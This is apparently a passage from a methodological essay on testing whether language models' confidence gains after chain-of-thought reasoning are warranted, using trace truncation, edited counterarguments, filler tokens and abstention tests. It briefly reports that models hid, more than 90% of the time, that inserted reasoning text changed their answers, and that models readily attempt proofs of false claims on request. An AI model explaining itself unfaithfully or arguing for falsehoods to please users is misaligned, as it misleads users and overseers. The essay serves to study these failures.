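One version of the test cuts off the reasoning trace before its conclusion. Welch and colleagues masked only the answer, which can leave other words that reveal it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more careful method, in which GPT-5 extracted the part of each trace that implied the answer without stating it and cut any remark that commented on the result.

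A second version argues for the opposite conclusion. In the same study, GPT-5 made the smallest edits it could, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, until the trace implied the wrong answer, and it kept the style and length the same. Such edits let an experimenter change the steps of a derivation while keeping its tone and expressions of doubt. In the Brazil case, the edited trace might say that Ecuador borders Brazil and count three countries. When the model's own trace was wrong, the opposite argument should be sound, so that the test includes both good and bad arguments against the model's conclusion.

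*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text inserted into the reasoning of three models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. When researchers asked the models to explain answers that extreme hints had changed, the models failed to mention the inserted text more than 90% of the time. Asking a model whether an argument persuaded it therefore can't replace the experiment.

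The third version replaces the trace with filler of the same length, such as a row of dots. If confidence still rises, the derivation wasn't responsible. But filler can help a model compute, as "Let me think." did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks, presumably because the model had nothing to work on. An experimenter can therefore compare the two positions. If confidence rises only when the filler comes after the question, and accuracy rises too, the model has probably worked something out silently. A rise with filler before the question is much more likely to be an artifact.

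The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Claims where the model's first guess was wrong | Trace without its conclusion | Argument for the opposite conclusion | Filler before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted change | Usually moves away from the guess | Most of the change remains | Large effect if sound, small if faulty | No change |
| The stated conclusion drives the number | Moves towards whatever the trace states | Most of the change disappears | Large effect only if it states its conclusion | No change |
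| Any fluent argument persuades the model | Moves towards whatever the trace argues | Most of the change remains | Large effect, sound or faulty | No change |
| The model defends its first guess | Moves further towards the guess | Most of the change remains | Small effect, sound or faulty | No change |
| Extra text raises confidence | Rises for true and false claims alike | The rise remains | The same rise | The same rise |

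The fourth column is the most informative. A model that ignores a faulty argument might be checking the steps or might be stubborn, and only its response to a sound argument against its first guess can show which. Similarly, a model that accepts a sound argument might be following it or might accept any argument. Even a good reasoner won't separate sound arguments from faulty ones perfectly, because some faulty arguments are hard to spot and deserve a little weight.

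Real changes can also have several causes. If a model's confidence rises by 0.3 with its own trace and by 0.1 with filler before the question, a reasonable first estimate is that a third of the 0.3 rise is not due to the argument.

### How large a change did the derivation allow?

A change can pass all these tests and still be too large. To find the limit, the experimenter needs the success rate t and the false-derivation rate f from the formula for fallible derivations, and measures both on a separate set of claims of the same kind. The success rate t is the share of true claims for which the model's trace ends with the conclusion that the claim is true, and f is the same share among false claims.

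Suppose the model starts at 0.5, its success rate is 0.8, and it reports 0.97 after deriving the claim.

| False-derivation rate f | Confidence the derivation allows | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

With f = 0.1, the rise is mostly warranted, though the reported confidence is slightly too high. With f = 0.5, most of the rise is an artifact, even though the derivation did provide some support. A reported confidence of 0.97 would be right only if f were about 0.025.

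Even the smaller overshoot can matter when mistakes have serious consequences. A confidence of 0.97 implies a 3% chance of being wrong, but the actual chance is 11%.

The estimates need a fair number of claims. If the model wrongly derives 10 out of 100 false claims, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.055 to 0.17, which allows a final confidence between 0.82 and 0.94. A report of 0.97 is clearly too high, at least if we take t as known. If the model wrongly derives 2 out of 20, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, and the upper limit on the allowed confidence is about 0.97, so 20 claims are too few to show that the same report is too high.

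The wording of the request can change f a lot. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests models by asking them to prove false mathematical statements. To check whether the models believed these statements, the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. A model that tries to prove whichever side the user names will produce arguments for false claims almost as readily as for true ones, which makes f nearly equal to t. The experimenter should therefore ask "Is this true?" when measuring the rates. If users usually write "Show that this is true", the rates for that wording should be measured separately.

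The starting figure may also need correcting. If 70% of the claims to which a model assigns 0.5 are true, the starting figure should be 0.7, and a derivation with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 justifies raising it to 0.95. Much of the rise from 0.5 then corrects earlier underconfidence, and the model could have made that correction without reasoning.

Error rates vary with the kind of derivation, so if there are enough claims, the experimenter should also measure t and f separately for short and long derivations.

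### Does the number guide what the model does?

To find out whether only the number has moved, the experimenter can give the model a decision that should depend on its confidence.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models act on their confidence, using multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. The models first had to choose one of four answers, and the researchers recorded their stated confidence and their calibrated answer-token probabilities. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 64% to 69%. Its earlier answer-token confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or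 abstain.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers pushed Gemma 3 27B's activations towards high or low confidence, much as in the backtracking experiments. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came through probability moving from the option to abstain towards the real answers. This is good evidence that something like confidence helps control what the model does.

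In the last phase, the prompt included an instruction to abstain whenever confidence was below a given threshold. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it literally. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

The same approach would work in the Brazil experiment. After each version of the trace, the experimenter could start a new conversation and offer the model one point for a right answer, minus four for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering is then worthwhile only above 80% confidence. If the model's stated confidence rises from 60% to 95% but it passes as often as before, the change is probably only in the number it reports. The experimenter should measure the model's confidence without mentioning the option to pass, because Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answer probabilities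 changed to reflect the threshold once the prompt included one.

A negative result is harder to interpret, since a model may have sensible confidence but fail to act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties meant they should have abstained often. Before using this test on the effects of reasoning, it makes sense to check that the model abstains more often on questions where it is less sure to begin with.

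A positive result doesn't establish that the change was warranted either. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for answer-token confidence, although answer-token confidence was the better guide to which answers were right. In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence stated on a ten-grade scale predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher across four models and two sets of questions. Answer-token confidence showed no consistent gap of this kind.

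A model that states higher confidence and stops passing has become more willing to commit to an answer, but we still need the truth labels to tell whether the change is warranted. Shakespeare's plays changed both Qwen3-32B's grades and its behaviour without making its algebra any more likely to be right.
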